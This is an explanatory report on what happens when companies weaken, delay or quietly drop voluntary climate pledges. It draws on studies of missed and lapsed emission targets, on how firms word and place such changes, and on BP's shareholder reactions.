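# What happens after industries revise or retract their voluntary pledges

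## What is a voluntary pledge, and what counts as retreating from it?

Companies and trade bodies often publicly promise to do more than the law requires, and some later weaken or withdraw the promise. Air New Zealand did so in July 2024. Two years earlier, it had pledged to cut its carbon emissions per unit of flying by 28.9% from 2019 levels by 2030. ABC News' *Air New Zealand scraps its 2030 carbon emissions target* reports that the airline had called itself the second carrier in the world to win approval for its plans from the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks corporate climate targets against climate science. In the notice that ended the pledge, *Air NZ withdraws from Science Based Targets initiative* (2024), the chief executive pointed to possible delays in the delivery of new aircraft. The airline also cited the cost and scarcity of alternative jet fuels and the state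 of government policy. Because so much was outside its control, it said it would "retract the 2030 target". It kept its goal of net zero by 2050, which means cutting emissions as far as possible and removing from the air as much as it still emits.

A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a company or trade body to do something that no law requires. Companies have made such pledges about carbon emissions, deforestation, advertising, the publication of clinical trials and the safety of AI systems. A self-regulatory code is a set of conduct rules that an industry writes for itself and polices itself.

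In *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public reports of 2,986 listed American companies and found that about 1,000 had emission targets by 2024, nearly 700 of them for net zero. They count a statement as a measurable target only if it is forward-looking and specifies the type of target, an amount and a year. Much corporate language does not meet these criteria, which makes retreats harder to identify, because a company can abandon a vague ambition without anyone being able to say when it did.

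### Contracts, laws and forecasts

Unlike contracts, most pledges have no counterparty who gave something in return and can ask a court to enforce the terms. In economic theory, the closest arrangement is a self-enforcing agreement. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) describes two parties who keep to the terms only while each expects to gain. No outsider judges whether a violation has occurred, and the injured party's only remedy is to stop dealing with the other. A pledge is looser still, because the public has usually agreed to nothing and a customer who would object may never learn of the breach. If a company writes its pledge into a loan or supply agreement, the pledge becomes part of a contract.

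Whoever makes a voluntary pledge can also withdraw it, whereas a law binds a company even if the company no longer agrees with it. A document required by law can still contain voluntary pledges. For example, New Zealand law requires Air New Zealand to publish a climate statement every year but lets the airline choose the targets in it.

A pledge is harder to distinguish from a forecast, and the same airline has since replaced one with the other. In May 2025 it introduced what it calls Emissions Guidance in place of the abandoned target, and Air New Zealand (2025) put the expected cut in net emissions from jet fuel at 20 to 25% by 2030. Air New Zealand's *Climate Statement 2026* (2026) raised the range to 25 to 30%. This can't be compared directly with the old figure of 28.9%, which measured emissions per unit of flying, because the new one measures total emissions after carbon credits. Part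 of the larger expected cut comes from credits that the airline now expects to have to buy under an international aviation scheme, and its gross emissions from jet fuel rose that year from 3.8 to 3.9 million tonnes. The airline says the guidance "is not a target", so missing it would be a forecasting error rather than a broken promise. The airline retreated from its pledge when it dropped the commitment in 2024, even if emissions later fall as forecast.

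### Why companies make pledges

Aldy and colleagues list the usual motives for making a pledge. Some customers will pay more for a greener product, good recruits may prefer an employer that they think improves the world, some investors want the same, and some managers simply care. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) studied companies whose emission targets ended in 2020. They found that announcing a target improved the tone of media coverage and the company's scores from environmental rating agencies, but did not measurably move its share price. Any reward therefore comes at the announcement, years before anyone can check whether the company met its target.

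Other pledges make sense only if competitors join. A company that gives up a profitable kind of advertising on its own hands its rivals an advantage, whereas a code covering the whole industry spreads the cost. Aldy and colleagues also describe a less innocent version, in which a company already developing a cleaner substitute gains if its rivals have to follow.

Companies also make pledges in the hope of heading off regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) set out the standard model. Organising and lobbying for a law is costly, so consumers will do it only if the law would bring them more than the campaign costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law would be worth $10 million to consumers and the campaign would cost $3 million. The industry can then forestall the law with voluntary restraint worth a little over $7 million, because the law would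 add less than the $3 million needed to get it passed. In data on toxic chemicals, the same economists found that firms cut their releases when the threat of regulation grew, as measured by membership of conservation groups. On this account, a pledge brings consumers real benefits, though smaller ones than the law would have brought, and the company has reason to keep it only while the threat lasts.

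Whether pledges reduce demand for law is less certain. In *Does private regulation preempt public regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part. A later replication, described in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), found no effect in its full sample, and an effect of less than two points out of 100 among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information. That is strong reason to doubt that pledges sway the general public much, but it bears less on officials and activists, whom an industry arguably most needs to persuade.

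### The forms a retreat takes

A revision is any change to a pledge before it falls due. A retreat is a revision or an omission that leaves the company promising less than before.

A *missed* pledge is a borderline case under that definition, because the company falls short without changing the pledge's wording. FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear all missed their 2020 emission targets, and Jiang and colleagues note that all three admitted it in their sustainability reports. A pledge has *lapsed* when the company stops reporting on it without saying whether it met it. Finnair had a 2020 emissions target, but that year its financial statements left the target out and offered new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Jiang and colleagues call such targets "disappeared",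 but only if the company's last report on the target predates the 2021 survey by CDP, the largest collector of corporate climate disclosures, and shows the target as unfinished. They leave out companies that stopped answering CDP altogether.

In most other retreats, the company changes the text of its pledge. *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) gives examples from the Net Zero Tracker, a project that follows such targets over time. Shell *lowered* its 2030 goal from a 20% cut in carbon intensity to a cut of 15 to 20%. UBS *delayed* a target from 2025 to 2035. Wells Fargo *narrowed* its coverage by dropping its targets for scope 3 emissions, which are those of a company's suppliers and customers. Tractor Supply, an American retailer, *withdrew* all its climate targets.

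A company can also keep the goal but make it *conditional or aspirational*. Volvo Cars had planned to sell only fully electric cars by 2030. In September 2024 it said it would move to full electrification "as and when the market conditions are suitable", according to a press release quoted in newmobility.news' *Volvo adjusts its electrification strategy* (2024). In the same release, it lowered its 2030 target to 90 to 100% "electrified" sales, which include plug-in hybrids, and made an all-electric range a "long-term aim". Some companies include conditions from the start. Constellation Energy's pledge of carbon-free electricity by 2040 is "subject to policy support and technology advancements", as Aldy and colleagues point out, so the company could miss the goal without revising the pledge.

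Finally, a whole group can *dissolve* its pledge. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which banks set up in 2021 to coordinate their climate commitments, shut down in October 2025 after its remaining members voted to close it (Reuters, *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025).

### When a revision is not a retreat

Many revisions strengthen a pledge. The accounting firm PwC found that 23% of companies had raised their climate ambitions and 18% had lowered them, according to OneStop ESG's summary, *PwC Finds 82% of Companies Hold or Accelerate Climate Targets*. Jiang and colleagues think that some of the companies behind the disappeared targets in their study quietly removed a goal that they were going to miss, while others replaced it with a stronger one for a later year.

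*Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) presents a scheme from the Conference Board, a business research group, that sorts changes to targets by their cause. A "technical recalibration" updates the baseline or method but keeps the ambition; for instance, new estimates of transport emissions recently changed the trend in eBay's reported scope 3 figures. A "feasibility reset" changes the level, scope or date because the original assumptions no longer hold. A "strategic retreat" cuts the ambition without a credible replacement plan. When the Conference Board asked sustainability executives what was likely to make them adjust or delay a target, 55% chose capital, cost or return on investment, 45% chose regulatory changes, and 37% chose technology readiness.

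The scheme is useful, but its middle category needs care. A reset that weakens a company's promise is still a retreat. It may be a defensible one, but the company's own explanation cannot establish that, because nearly any company can say that its goal proved harder than expected. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of that excuse and found that the companies that missed their 2020 targets had not set more ambitious ones than the companies that met them.

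Companies are sometimes right to withdraw a pledge. Net Zero Tracker's *Companies are not ditching net zero* (2024) argues that much of what looked like backtracking that year was companies retracting claims of carbon neutrality that they could not substantiate, and that this was a welcome change. That seems right, since a company that stops making a false claim misleads fewer people, even though it also promises less. But the article is more optimistic about the general trend than its opening list of retreats, from Shell to Unilever, would suggest.

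### A simple model of the decision

Telser's party to a self-enforcing agreement compares the gain from violating it with the loss that follows if the other side finds out. The same comparison works for a pledge. Let S be what the company saves in a year by dropping it, p the chance that someone who matters to the company notices, and L the loss over that year if they do. Dropping the pledge pays when

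S > p × L

In an invented example, a manufacturer's pledge costs it $4 million a year, and being exposed for abandoning the pledge would cost it $50 million in lost business. If the chance of exposure is 0.2, the expected loss is $10 million, so the company does better to keep its word. If it instead puts the change deep inside a long report, much as UBS disclosed its ten-year delay on page 44, by Tatlow's account, the chance of exposure might fall to 0.05. The expected loss would then be $2.5 million, and retreating would save the company money. The break-even chance is 0.08, which is the $4 million saving divided by the $50 million loss. The real chance of exposure may well be low, given that only three of the 88 companies with missed targets in Jiang and colleagues' sample attracted any media coverage of the failure.

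Retreating quietly lowers p, but the design of a pledge can raise p or L. If the manufacturer had agreed to publish audited progress every year, p might be 0.5 and the expected loss $25 million. If it had put down a deposit that it would forfeit by retreating, L might be $100 million. Even the quiet retreat would then have an expected loss of $5 million and would no longer be profitable.

Customers may punish a company once for retreating, but the company saves money every year. Three years of savings total $12 million, more than a single expected loss of $10 million, so a patient company might retreat even when the public can see it.

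S must also count only the saving beyond what the company would have done anyway. Aldy and colleagues show that a voluntary target may add nothing where the carbon price is at least as high as a company's private benefit from cutting emissions. S is then close to zero and the company can keep its pledge indefinitely, so a pledge's survival alone is poor evidence that it changed anything.

A company can also keep part of a pledge. Aldy and colleagues consider a company that makes a pledge to improve its image and fears being accused of greenwashing, or pretending to be environmentally responsible. Each cut in emissions makes a successful accusation less likely. If each percentage point of cuts lowers that chance by half a percentage point, and a successful accusation would cost the company $50 million, each point is worth $250,000 to the company. It will keep cutting emissions until the next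 point costs more than that, which may be well short of what it promised.

The model leaves out managers' convictions, among other things. Managers may keep a pledge at a loss because they believe in it, and a new chief executive may drop it even if S, p and L have not changed.

Keeping a pledge can also be expensive when opponents attack it. Some American lawmakers alleged that membership of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance breached antitrust law, according to Reuters, which gave banks facing that accusation a reason to leave besides the cost of cutting emissions. If A is the cost of such attacks, retreating is worthwhile when S + A > p × L, but A depends on politics and can change with an election.

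Companies also watch each other. The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak. TerraDaily reported that six large American banks left after the 2024 presidential election and that Canadian and Japanese lenders followed. This sequence is consistent with each departure making the next one easier, since a bank that leaves alongside others stands out less and L falls. But it doesn't prove that, because banks with business in the United States all faced the same political change. Departures may also hurt the companies that stay. If Malhotra and colleagues are right that a voluntary programme weakens the demand for regulation only when nearly the whole industry belongs to it, a few large exits can remove that benefit for everyone still keeping the pledge.

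## How are retreats announced, and how many are never announced?

A company that weakens a pledge also has to decide whether and how to announce the change. That choice largely determines p, the chance that someone who matters to the company notices. In the fullest count of these choices, a study of 2020 targets by Jiang and colleagues, more than three times as many companies stopped mentioning their targets as reported missing them.

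### What became of the 2020 targets

CDP's annual survey asks companies whether they have an emissions target, what it covers, when it ends and how much of it they have completed. From answers for 2010 to 2021, Jiang and colleagues selected the targets most relevant to investors. Each target had to address scope 1 (the company's own emissions) or scope 2 (emissions from the energy it buys), cover more than 80% of the company's emissions in the relevant scope, and run for more than three years. They excluded scope 3 because companies have less control over it and measure it less consistently. The 1,041 companies with such targets produced about 5% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2020 and had promised an average cut of 24%.

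Of the companies, 633 (61%) reported meeting their targets and 88 (8.5%) reported missing them. The other 320 (31%) let their targets lapse. Because these figures come from what companies told CDP, the researchers checked them against emission cuts from real measures such as energy efficiency and renewable power. The companies that reported a miss had cut less than those that reported success.

The figure of 320 is probably too low. A company with several targets was counted as a success if it met one and missed none, even if another had lapsed. Excluding companies that stopped answering CDP probably lowers the figure further.

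Lapsed targets can make an industry look more reliable than it is. Only two energy companies reported missing a target, but about 39% of companies in the sector had let their targets lapse, the highest share of any sector. Materials companies, such as steel and cement makers, had the highest share of reported misses, at around 14%.

Surprisingly, companies met their targets less often in countries where the law requires environmental disclosure or puts a price on carbon, because more of their targets lapsed. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it easier to drop a target than to admit missing it, or that companies elsewhere may report lower-quality successes because nobody checks. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Lapses and misses were both rarer in countries with a freer press, and lapses were rarer among companies whose emissions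 received more media coverage. This is consistent with scrutiny keeping companies honest, but these countries and companies also differ in many other ways.

### What the lapsed targets hid

Some companies have apparently dropped emissions targets that they were about to meet. Jiang and colleagues compared lapsed targets set in tonnes, rather than per unit of output, with the emissions the same companies reported for 2020. They found that 63.2% of these companies would have missed their targets, while the remaining third or so would have met them.

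The group's emission cuts were not significantly different from those of the successful companies, but its members had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains few of the lapses, since only 15% happened in 2020.

If 63.2% held for all 320 companies, about 202 of them would have missed their targets. Adding the 88 reported misses gives 290, or 28% of the sample, instead of the 8.5% apparent from CDP's data. This figure is rough because it applies a result for targets in tonnes to other kinds of targets. It may also be too low, because emissions in 2020 were unusually low. But even if the true rate were half of 63.2%, more companies would have left a miss unreported than reported one.

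### What companies and newspapers reported

Companies that report a missed target to CDP often don't tell the public. Twelve of the 1,041 companies issued a press release on the outcome of their target, and all twelve had met it. Jiang and colleagues then looked for the sustainability reports of the 88 companies that missed their targets and found 78. Only 26 of these reports, a third, acknowledged the miss. Sixteen used plain words such as "failed" or "missed", while in the other ten readers had to compare the target with the result.

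Journalists rarely reported outcomes that companies had not disclosed themselves. News articles covered the outcome at 48 of the successful companies, including all twelve that had put out a press release, but they covered only three of the 88 misses and none of the lapses. All three were among the 16 misses that companies had admitted in plain words, so about one in five of the admitted misses received coverage, compared with none of the other 72.

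The search behind these numbers covered only headlines, and a headline had to contain an environmental word, a word such as "target" or "pledge", and a word for the outcome. For failures, the outcome words were "fail", "miss", "short of", "shy of" and "behind". The search would have excluded articles that mentioned a missed target only in the body text, as well as headlines that said a company had "scrapped" or "abandoned" a goal. Because of that second exclusion, the finding that lapsed targets received no coverage is weaker than the finding for missed ones.

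Even so, the rate of three in 88 gives a first value for p of 0.034. The manufacturer in the earlier example saved $4 million a year by dropping its pledge and stood to lose $50 million if exposed. At that value of p, its expected loss is only $1.7 million, and exposure would have to cost more than $117 million for keeping the pledge to be the cheaper choice. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 10%, which includes the manufacturer's break-even chance of 8%.

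A company can also be found out without the press. CDP gave its investor members the 2020 results in October 2021, and rating agencies, campaigners, large customers and employees can all read a sustainability report. The real p must therefore be higher than the press figure. It would be more useful to know whether the people who had the data acted on it.

### Rewards for promising, few penalties for missing

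Jiang and colleagues tested whether the stock market reacted when CDP released its data to investors, when a company with a missed target published its sustainability report, and when a news article appeared. Over the three days around each date, they found no significant abnormal return, which is the part of a share-price change not explained by the whole market's movements. Trading volumes did not respond to the missed targets either.

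They then compared companies that had missed their targets with companies that had met them, before and after the results came out. The companies that missed did not receive significantly more environmental proposals from shareholders, worse media coverage or lower environmental scores from two large rating providers, except that those that had missed an *easy* target got a lower score from MSCI, one of the two providers. The researchers also tested whether investors had already reacted to earlier progress reports, whether they excused companies because the targets were ambitious or because of the pandemic, and whether emissions did not matter in some industries. None of these explained the lack of a penalty.

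The study rules out a large, immediate penalty fairly well, but its lack of significant effects does not prove that nobody cared. With only 88 missed targets, a modest penalty could go undetected. The data end in 2021, so they would not show a penalty that took two or three years to arrive, and the figures on shareholder proposals cover only American companies.

Setting a target had clearer benefits, in the form of better ratings and warmer coverage. The press also covered more companies when they announced their 2020 targets (89) than when the targets ended (51). Jiang and colleagues found that companies which set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental records. They interpret this as a sign that companies had noticed how few consequences follow a broken promise. Cleaner companies may also have gone first because their targets were easier to meet.

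Two companies, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, do seem to have faced consequences after newspaper headlines reported their missed targets. From the day before the article to ten trading days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8% relative to the market and FedEx's by 4.2%. Shareholders submitted environmental proposals to both companies the following year.

This is weak evidence, because the window covers twelve trading days, against three in the main test, which leaves more time for unrelated events to move the share price. Suppose a share typically strays from the market by 1.5% in a day. Over twelve days, random movements of that size add up to about 5% (1.5% times the square root of 12), so falls like these would be unremarkable even if no investor had read the articles. If the articles did cause the falls, that would fit a worry raised by Jiang and colleagues, that the public may end up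 punishing companies that are frank about a failure more than companies that hide it.

### Changes before the deadline

Companies often rewrite a target years before it is due, so a study of only how targets ended will miss much of what happened to them. Aldy and colleagues built the Harvard database partly to record such changes. Research assistants took the targets from the public reports of companies in the Russell 3000, an index covering about 98% of the American stock market by value. Supervisors checked the entries, and language models compiled a second version from the same documents so that the team could look into every disagreement. Finally, the team emailed each company its entry and asked for corrections.

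Of the companies that had announced at least one emission target, 83% had revised one before its target year. About 42% of the revisions lowered the level of ambition, 15% raised it and 44% left it where it was. (The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.)

The 42% is a share of revisions, and one company can make several. Neither it nor the 83% is the share of companies that retreated. The classification is also based only on a target's level, not its date. A company that moves a 50% cut from 2030 to 2040 has plainly retreated, but it counts as keeping its ambition. A company that swaps an 80% cut by 2050 for a 50% cut by 2030 counts as lowering its ambition, although it may now have to act sooner. Aldy and colleagues write that companies much more commonly "advance" the target year, especially where the level stays the same. If that means bringing the deadline forward, some of the revisions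 in the 44% are improvements.

Pledge histories vary, as two electric utilities show. AEP pledged to cut emissions by about 4% in the early 2000s and 10% over the following decade. By 2018 it was promising 80% by 2050, and it later moved that date to 2030 and added a net-zero goal. Xcel Energy promised to cut its emissions per unit of electricity by 7% between 2004 and 2012, and missed that target. It also missed its next one, a 23% cut in total emissions by 2017, according to Aldy and colleagues' analysis of its power plants. In 2018 it pledged 80% by 2030. Both companies now have much larger targets than they began with, but a company has little reason to mention missed pledges like Xcel's, which would help people judge its current one.

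Other counts are much more positive. According to DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025*, PwC analysed more than 4,000 companies that report to CDP and found that 37% had raised their ambition and 16% had scaled it back. Part of the gap must arise because PwC counted companies, while the Harvard team counted revisions over 25 years. PwC also relied on what companies chose to tell CDP, which may explain another part.

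That reliance is a problem for most earlier research, including the study of 2020 targets. CDP chooses which companies to survey, and some of them don't reply, reply only in certain years, or ask it to keep their answers private. These gaps hardly mattered in the early 2010s, when CDP listed more American companies with targets than the Harvard team could find in public documents. But by 2023, of the thousand or so Russell 3000 companies with a target in either source, 58% appeared only in the Harvard database, 3% only in CDP's data and 39% in both.

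This evidence doesn't show how the missing companies behave when a target goes wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that the companies in their sample had higher market values and better environmental records than others reporting to CDP. Companies that avoid the survey are probably not more open about their failures, so a lapse rate of 31% is more likely to be too low than too high for companies in general. But this is a guess, and Aldy and colleagues leave the study of disclosure to later work.

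The Harvard team also found that the press rarely reports on targets in the first place. They had a language model search *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times* and *Barron's* from 2005 to 2023 for corporate emission targets. It found articles on climate or environmental topics for 374 of the companies, but identified targets at only 27 of them. The companies' own documents revealed targets at another 301 of the 374. The model may have missed some articles, but a newspaper that never reported a pledge is unlikely to notice when the pledge changes. This suggests that p is low from the day a company makes its promise.

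The database stops at 2024, and Salvador (2026) points out in *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* that its figures do not count companies changing their targets in 2026. Evidence on the recent political backlash against climate policy has to come from other sources.

### Steady totals, weaker targets

The broadest recent count, Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026), at first sight shows little retreat. Of the 4,062 governments and companies it tracks, 1,926 (47%) have a net-zero target or something similar, the same share as in 2025, and 92% of all those tracked kept the same or a similar status. Among the 1,957 listed companies, 64% have a net-zero target. The share with a target slipped from 52% to 51% in the United States and rose from 23% to 28% in China. Sustainability Online's *64% of the world's largest companies have net-zero targets* (2026)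 quotes the project's conclusion that there is "little evidence of widespread abandonment".

This kind of count misses most of the retreats described so far because it includes every company that has any net-zero target. Shell still counts after lowering its 2030 goal and dropping its 2035 goal, since it still promises net zero by 2050. A company can also keep its target but exclude some emissions from it. Sustainability Online reports that 93% of companies' targets cover scope 1 and 2 but only 48% fully cover scope 3, which makes up nearly all of an oil company's or a bank's emissions.

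For this reason, Net Zero Tracker also examined the 50 largest listed companies more closely, looking for weaker milestones, narrower coverage and commitments reworded as aspirations. More of these companies had weakened or dropped targets than had strengthened them. Most of the weakening had happened since 2024, particularly at financial institutions and at oil and gas companies. These 50 companies are not a representative sample of nearly two thousand, and they are more exposed to political attack than most. But journalists and investors also watch them most closely, so quiet revisions probably happen at other companies too.

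Some companies, however, are evidently strengthening their net-zero targets while others weaken theirs, changes that can't be seen in the steady total. The share of companies with net-zero targets that also have a plan for reaching them rose from 69% to 78% in a year, and the share that meet all seven of the project's minimum standards rose from 7% to 11%.

### Where companies put the change, and what they call it

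Tatlow compared successive versions of companies' targets and noted where each change appeared and how the company worded it. Her six cases are below. Shell's wording comes from Gabbatiss (2024), *Shell abandons 2035 emissions target and weakens 2030 goal*.

| Company | What changed | Where it appeared | The company's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 2030 cut in carbon intensity lowered from 20% to 15–20%; 2035 target of 45% dropped | Small print on page 49 of a report | "updated", "retire" |
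| UBS | Target moved from 2025 to 2035 | Page 44 of a sustainability report | "replaced" |
| Wells Fargo | Scope 3 targets dropped | Drop-down section of a web page | "discontinued", "adjusting" |
| HSBC | Net zero for its own operations, travel and supply chain moved from 2030 to 2050, with a 40% cut instead | Web page | "revisited" |
| Volvo | 2030 cut in emissions lowered from 75% to 65–75% | Press release | "adjustment" |
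| Tractor Supply | All climate targets dropped | Last of five points in a list carried by a news report | "withdraw" |

Tatlow chose these cases to illustrate how companies obscure a change, so they don't show how common the practice is. Some companies announce changes openly. Air New Zealand used the word "retract" in a public notice, and Aldy and colleagues mention that PepsiCo announced in 2025 that it was moving its net-zero date from 2040 to 2050. A large company may expect people to find out anyway, in which case announcing the change does it little extra harm and lets it give its own explanation first.

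A company can update, replace, revisit or adjust a target upwards as easily as downwards, so for most of the words in the table, the reader has to find the old figure to learn what happened. Only "discontinued" and "withdraw" plainly mean that something has ended. "Retire" comes close, but people normally use it for something that has finished its work, and Shell's 2035 target had more than a decade left to run. Neutral wording also makes retreats hard to find by keyword, and a search for "fail" or "miss" would find none of these six.

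More subtly, Shell and Volvo also each replaced a single target figure with a range that kept the old figure as its upper end. Each company can now keep its promise by reaching the lower end. Shell's old target was to go from 79 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of energy sold to 63 grams by 2030. Under the new one, it can stop at about 67 grams, which is three quarters of the promised cut.

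Where a company announces a retreat matters as much as how it words it. A change on page 44 or page 49 of a report is hard to find, but it stays on the record. Shell also printed its previous targets for comparison, which Tatlow counts in its favour. On a web page, the company can overwrite the old pledge, leaving later readers with nothing to compare unless somebody saved a copy. The changes on Wells Fargo's and HSBC's web pages were therefore harder to reconstruct than the one in UBS's report. Volvo's press release was the most visible of the six, but even there the company called the change an adjustment.

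Tatlow recommends that companies summarize their targets, and any material changes to them, on one page at the front of the report. She also recommends that they explain in plain language what changed and why, use the same terms from year to year and keep old versions of their targets online. Probably her most demanding recommendation is that a change should get as much publicity as the original announcement, so a company that launched a target with a press release and an event would have to do the same when weakening it. Few companies would volunteer to do this, but outsiders can provide some of that publicity. In early 2027, Net Zero Tracker plans to launch a public tool for following changes to corporate targets.

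### The reasons companies give

Many companies blame circumstances outside their control. Air New Zealand cited aircraft deliveries and fuel. According to Aldy and colleagues, Walmart stressed how much depended on others, including governments, when it warned that it would probably miss its 2025 target. TotalEnergies said that current public policy was inadequate for a net-zero plan.

Such explanations can be true. They are most convincing when the company named the condition from the start and it later worsened. An airline that said in 2022 that its target depended on new aircraft arriving on time has a good excuse if they arrive late. The excuse is much weaker if the obstacle was already obvious when the company made the pledge.

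Shell gave different reasons for revising its two targets in March 2024. It said it was dropping the 2035 target because of "uncertainty in the pace of change in the energy transition". That uncertainty already existed when Shell adopted its transition plan in 2021.

Shell's explanation for lowering its 2030 target was franker. Gabbatiss reports that the chief executive, Wael Sawan, attributed the change to "a strategic shift" away from selling electricity, including renewable power. Shell had promised to cut the *average* emissions per unit of energy it sells, not the total emissions from the fuels its customers burn. It could do that by selling more renewable electricity alongside the same amount of oil and gas. In 2023 Shell closed its businesses supplying energy to homes in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany. With less low-carbon electricity in the mix, the average falls more slowly.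 Shell's stated reason for lowering the target was therefore a business decision of its own that had made the target harder to reach.

Shell's retreat may have been good business. Shell argued that demand for oil and gas would fall more slowly than output from existing fields, so new investment was necessary, and it planned to expand its liquefied natural gas business by up to 30% by 2030. The International Energy Agency had concluded that a world on track to limit warming to 1.5°C would need no new oil and gas production. An investor could agree with Shell's demand forecast and still conclude that the company had retreated by choice. Whether a company retreats by choice or because of an outside obstacle matters for predicting what other companies will do. Better technology or a supportive government would help a company facing an obstacle, but would not necessarily bring back a pledge that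 its managers no longer want.

### Claims that were never sound

Some defenders of corporate climate pledges think this sort of accounting is too harsh. In his December 2024 article, John Lang, who leads Net Zero Tracker, defended many apparent retreats as withdrawals of unsound carbon-neutrality claims. He pointed out that lawsuits over misleading environmental claims were multiplying, and that some companies were giving up carbon credits and cutting their own emissions instead.

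The argument depends on the difference between carbon neutrality and net zero. Aldy and colleagues explain that a company can become carbon neutral largely by buying credits for emission cuts made elsewhere, such as at a renewable energy project, while a net-zero target implies that it will cut its own emissions first. They add that the two strategies can look much alike in practice. A company that emits 100,000 tonnes a year might buy credits for all of it and call itself carbon neutral, then drop the claim and promise to cut its emissions to 60,000 tonnes. On paper, its target has risen from zero to 60,000 tonnes, so it promises less than before. But if most of the credits paid for projects that would have gone ahead anyway, the new promise will do more for the climate than the old one did.

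This is a good reason not to treat every withdrawn claim as a loss, and it may account for some of the lapsed targets that companies would have met. It explains much less about the six retreats in the table, because none of them, as Tatlow describes them, consisted of retracting a carbon-neutrality claim. Shell, for example, lowered its target from 20% to 15%, which will not give its customers cleaner energy.

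Lang was also writing when the number of corporate targets had grown by 23% in 18 months, so it was reasonable to see the retreats as a few weak companies leaving an expanding movement. Two years later, Net Zero Tracker reports that the growth has stalled. Lang's argument fits a company that drops its carbon credits and starts cutting its own emissions, but the project's review of the largest companies found weaker milestones and narrower coverage, which are changes to the emissions cuts themselves.

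## Do investors, customers, campaigners or staff make a company pay?

Most retreats go almost unnoticed, but anyone with an interest in BP knew when it gave up its plan to shrink its oil and gas business, so p in the earlier model was close to 1. If the retreat did BP little harm, L, the loss that follows once people know, must have been small. Some investors also pressed BP to keep the plan while others pressed it to drop it, and BP's share price and shareholder votes are public.

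### BP's share price

In August 2020 BP promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40% from 2019 levels by 2030. It also planned to increase low-carbon investment tenfold and not to explore for oil in any new country, according to World Oil's *BP cuts dividend, focusing cash on low-carbon investments*. In February 2023 it reduced the planned cut to 25%, which would leave output at 2 million barrels a day. Two years later it dropped the cut entirely. In *Growing shareholder value* (2025), BP said it expected to produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030, and in a footnote it "retired" every aim first announced on 4 August 2020. On the same baseline, the original 40% cut implied output of about 1.6 million barrels a day, so BP's planned output for 2030 rose by roughly half in under five years.

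| Date | News about the pledge | Other news | BP's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2020 | 40% cut in output promised | Dividend cut | Up 7.4% by mid-morning |
| 7 February 2023 | Cut lowered to 25% | Record annual profit, higher dividend, share buybacks | Up 8% |
| 10 February 2025 | None | Hedge fund revealed as a shareholder | Up 7% |
| 26 February 2025 | Cut dropped, output to grow | Smaller buyback | Down 1.7% in the afternoon |

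BP's shares rose by about as much when it made the promise as when it first weakened it, but neither rise measures what investors thought of the pledge, because a share price reflects the sum of the market's reactions. Investors may have changed their minds in between, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made oil and gas far more profitable. Reuters' *BP's shares hit 3-1/2-year high after it cuts emissions targets* (2023) lists the record profit and larger payouts announced on the same day as the retreat. Given the 8% rise that followed, the retreat added 2% if the payouts alone were worth 6%, but cost shareholders 2% if the payouts were worth 10%. The record profit is probably the weakest of the rival explanations, because the latest quarter's profit had narrowly missed expectations, according to Business Standard's *bp slows transition to renewable energy as oil bonanza continues*.

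In February 2025 BP abandoned its pledge to cut output, and its shares fell. However, Evans (2025), in *All change as BP talks up long-term returns*, connected the fall to the next share buyback, which BP set at $750 million to $1 billion, down from $1.75 billion the quarter before.

Investors had also had time to see this retreat coming, and share prices move less on news that investors already expect. Suppose that dropping the output cut added 5% to the value of the shares, and that investors had already thought it 80% likely. Four fifths of the gain would already be in the price, so the shares would rise only 1% on the day, and a disappointing buyback could easily hide that.

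### An investor who wanted a retreat

The hedge fund in the table was Elliott Investment Management, which buys stakes in companies and presses them to change. City AM's *BP to target shareholder returns as firm plans fundamental reset* reports that news of its stake added to talk of an overhaul of BP's strategy and board. Elliott could easily make a case for change because BP's shares had lagged its rivals'. By February 2023, three years into chief executive Bernard Looney's plan to move away from oil and gas, they were roughly flat, while Shell's had gained 17% and Exxon's nearly 80%, according to Business Standard.

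In the model, this kind of pressure is part of A, the cost of attacks on a company that *keeps* its pledge. It can frighten managers more than a campaign by environmentalists, because an activist fund can try to replace them. Murray Auchincloss, Looney's successor, told investors in February 2025 that BP had gone "too far, too fast", TerraDaily reported.

The market was not necessarily rewarding BP for retreating, though. Investors who bought the shares on news of Elliott's arrival could have been hoping for lower costs, asset sales or less debt, all of which BP also promised that month. The poor returns under Looney do not isolate the effect of the pledge either, since BP differed from Exxon in many ways besides its climate targets.

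### Votes against the chair

Few shareholders protested BP's first retreat by voting against its chair, Helge Lund. Five British pension schemes opposed him in 2023, but he won about 90% of votes, and a resolution for stronger emissions targets got 16.75%, according to Morningstar's *BP AGM chair re-elected, climate resolution fails*. Lund's support rose to 95.89% in 2024. After the second retreat it fell to 75.7%, according to Argus Media's *BP defends pivot in face of investor discontent* (2025).

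Some of the dissenters gave their reasons in a record of voting intentions kept by PRI, a United Nations-backed network of investors. The Norwegian pension company KLP objected that BP had eliminated significant climate targets and changed its strategy without asking shareholders. A vote against a chair doesn't show whether an investor is objecting over the climate, shareholders' rights or both.

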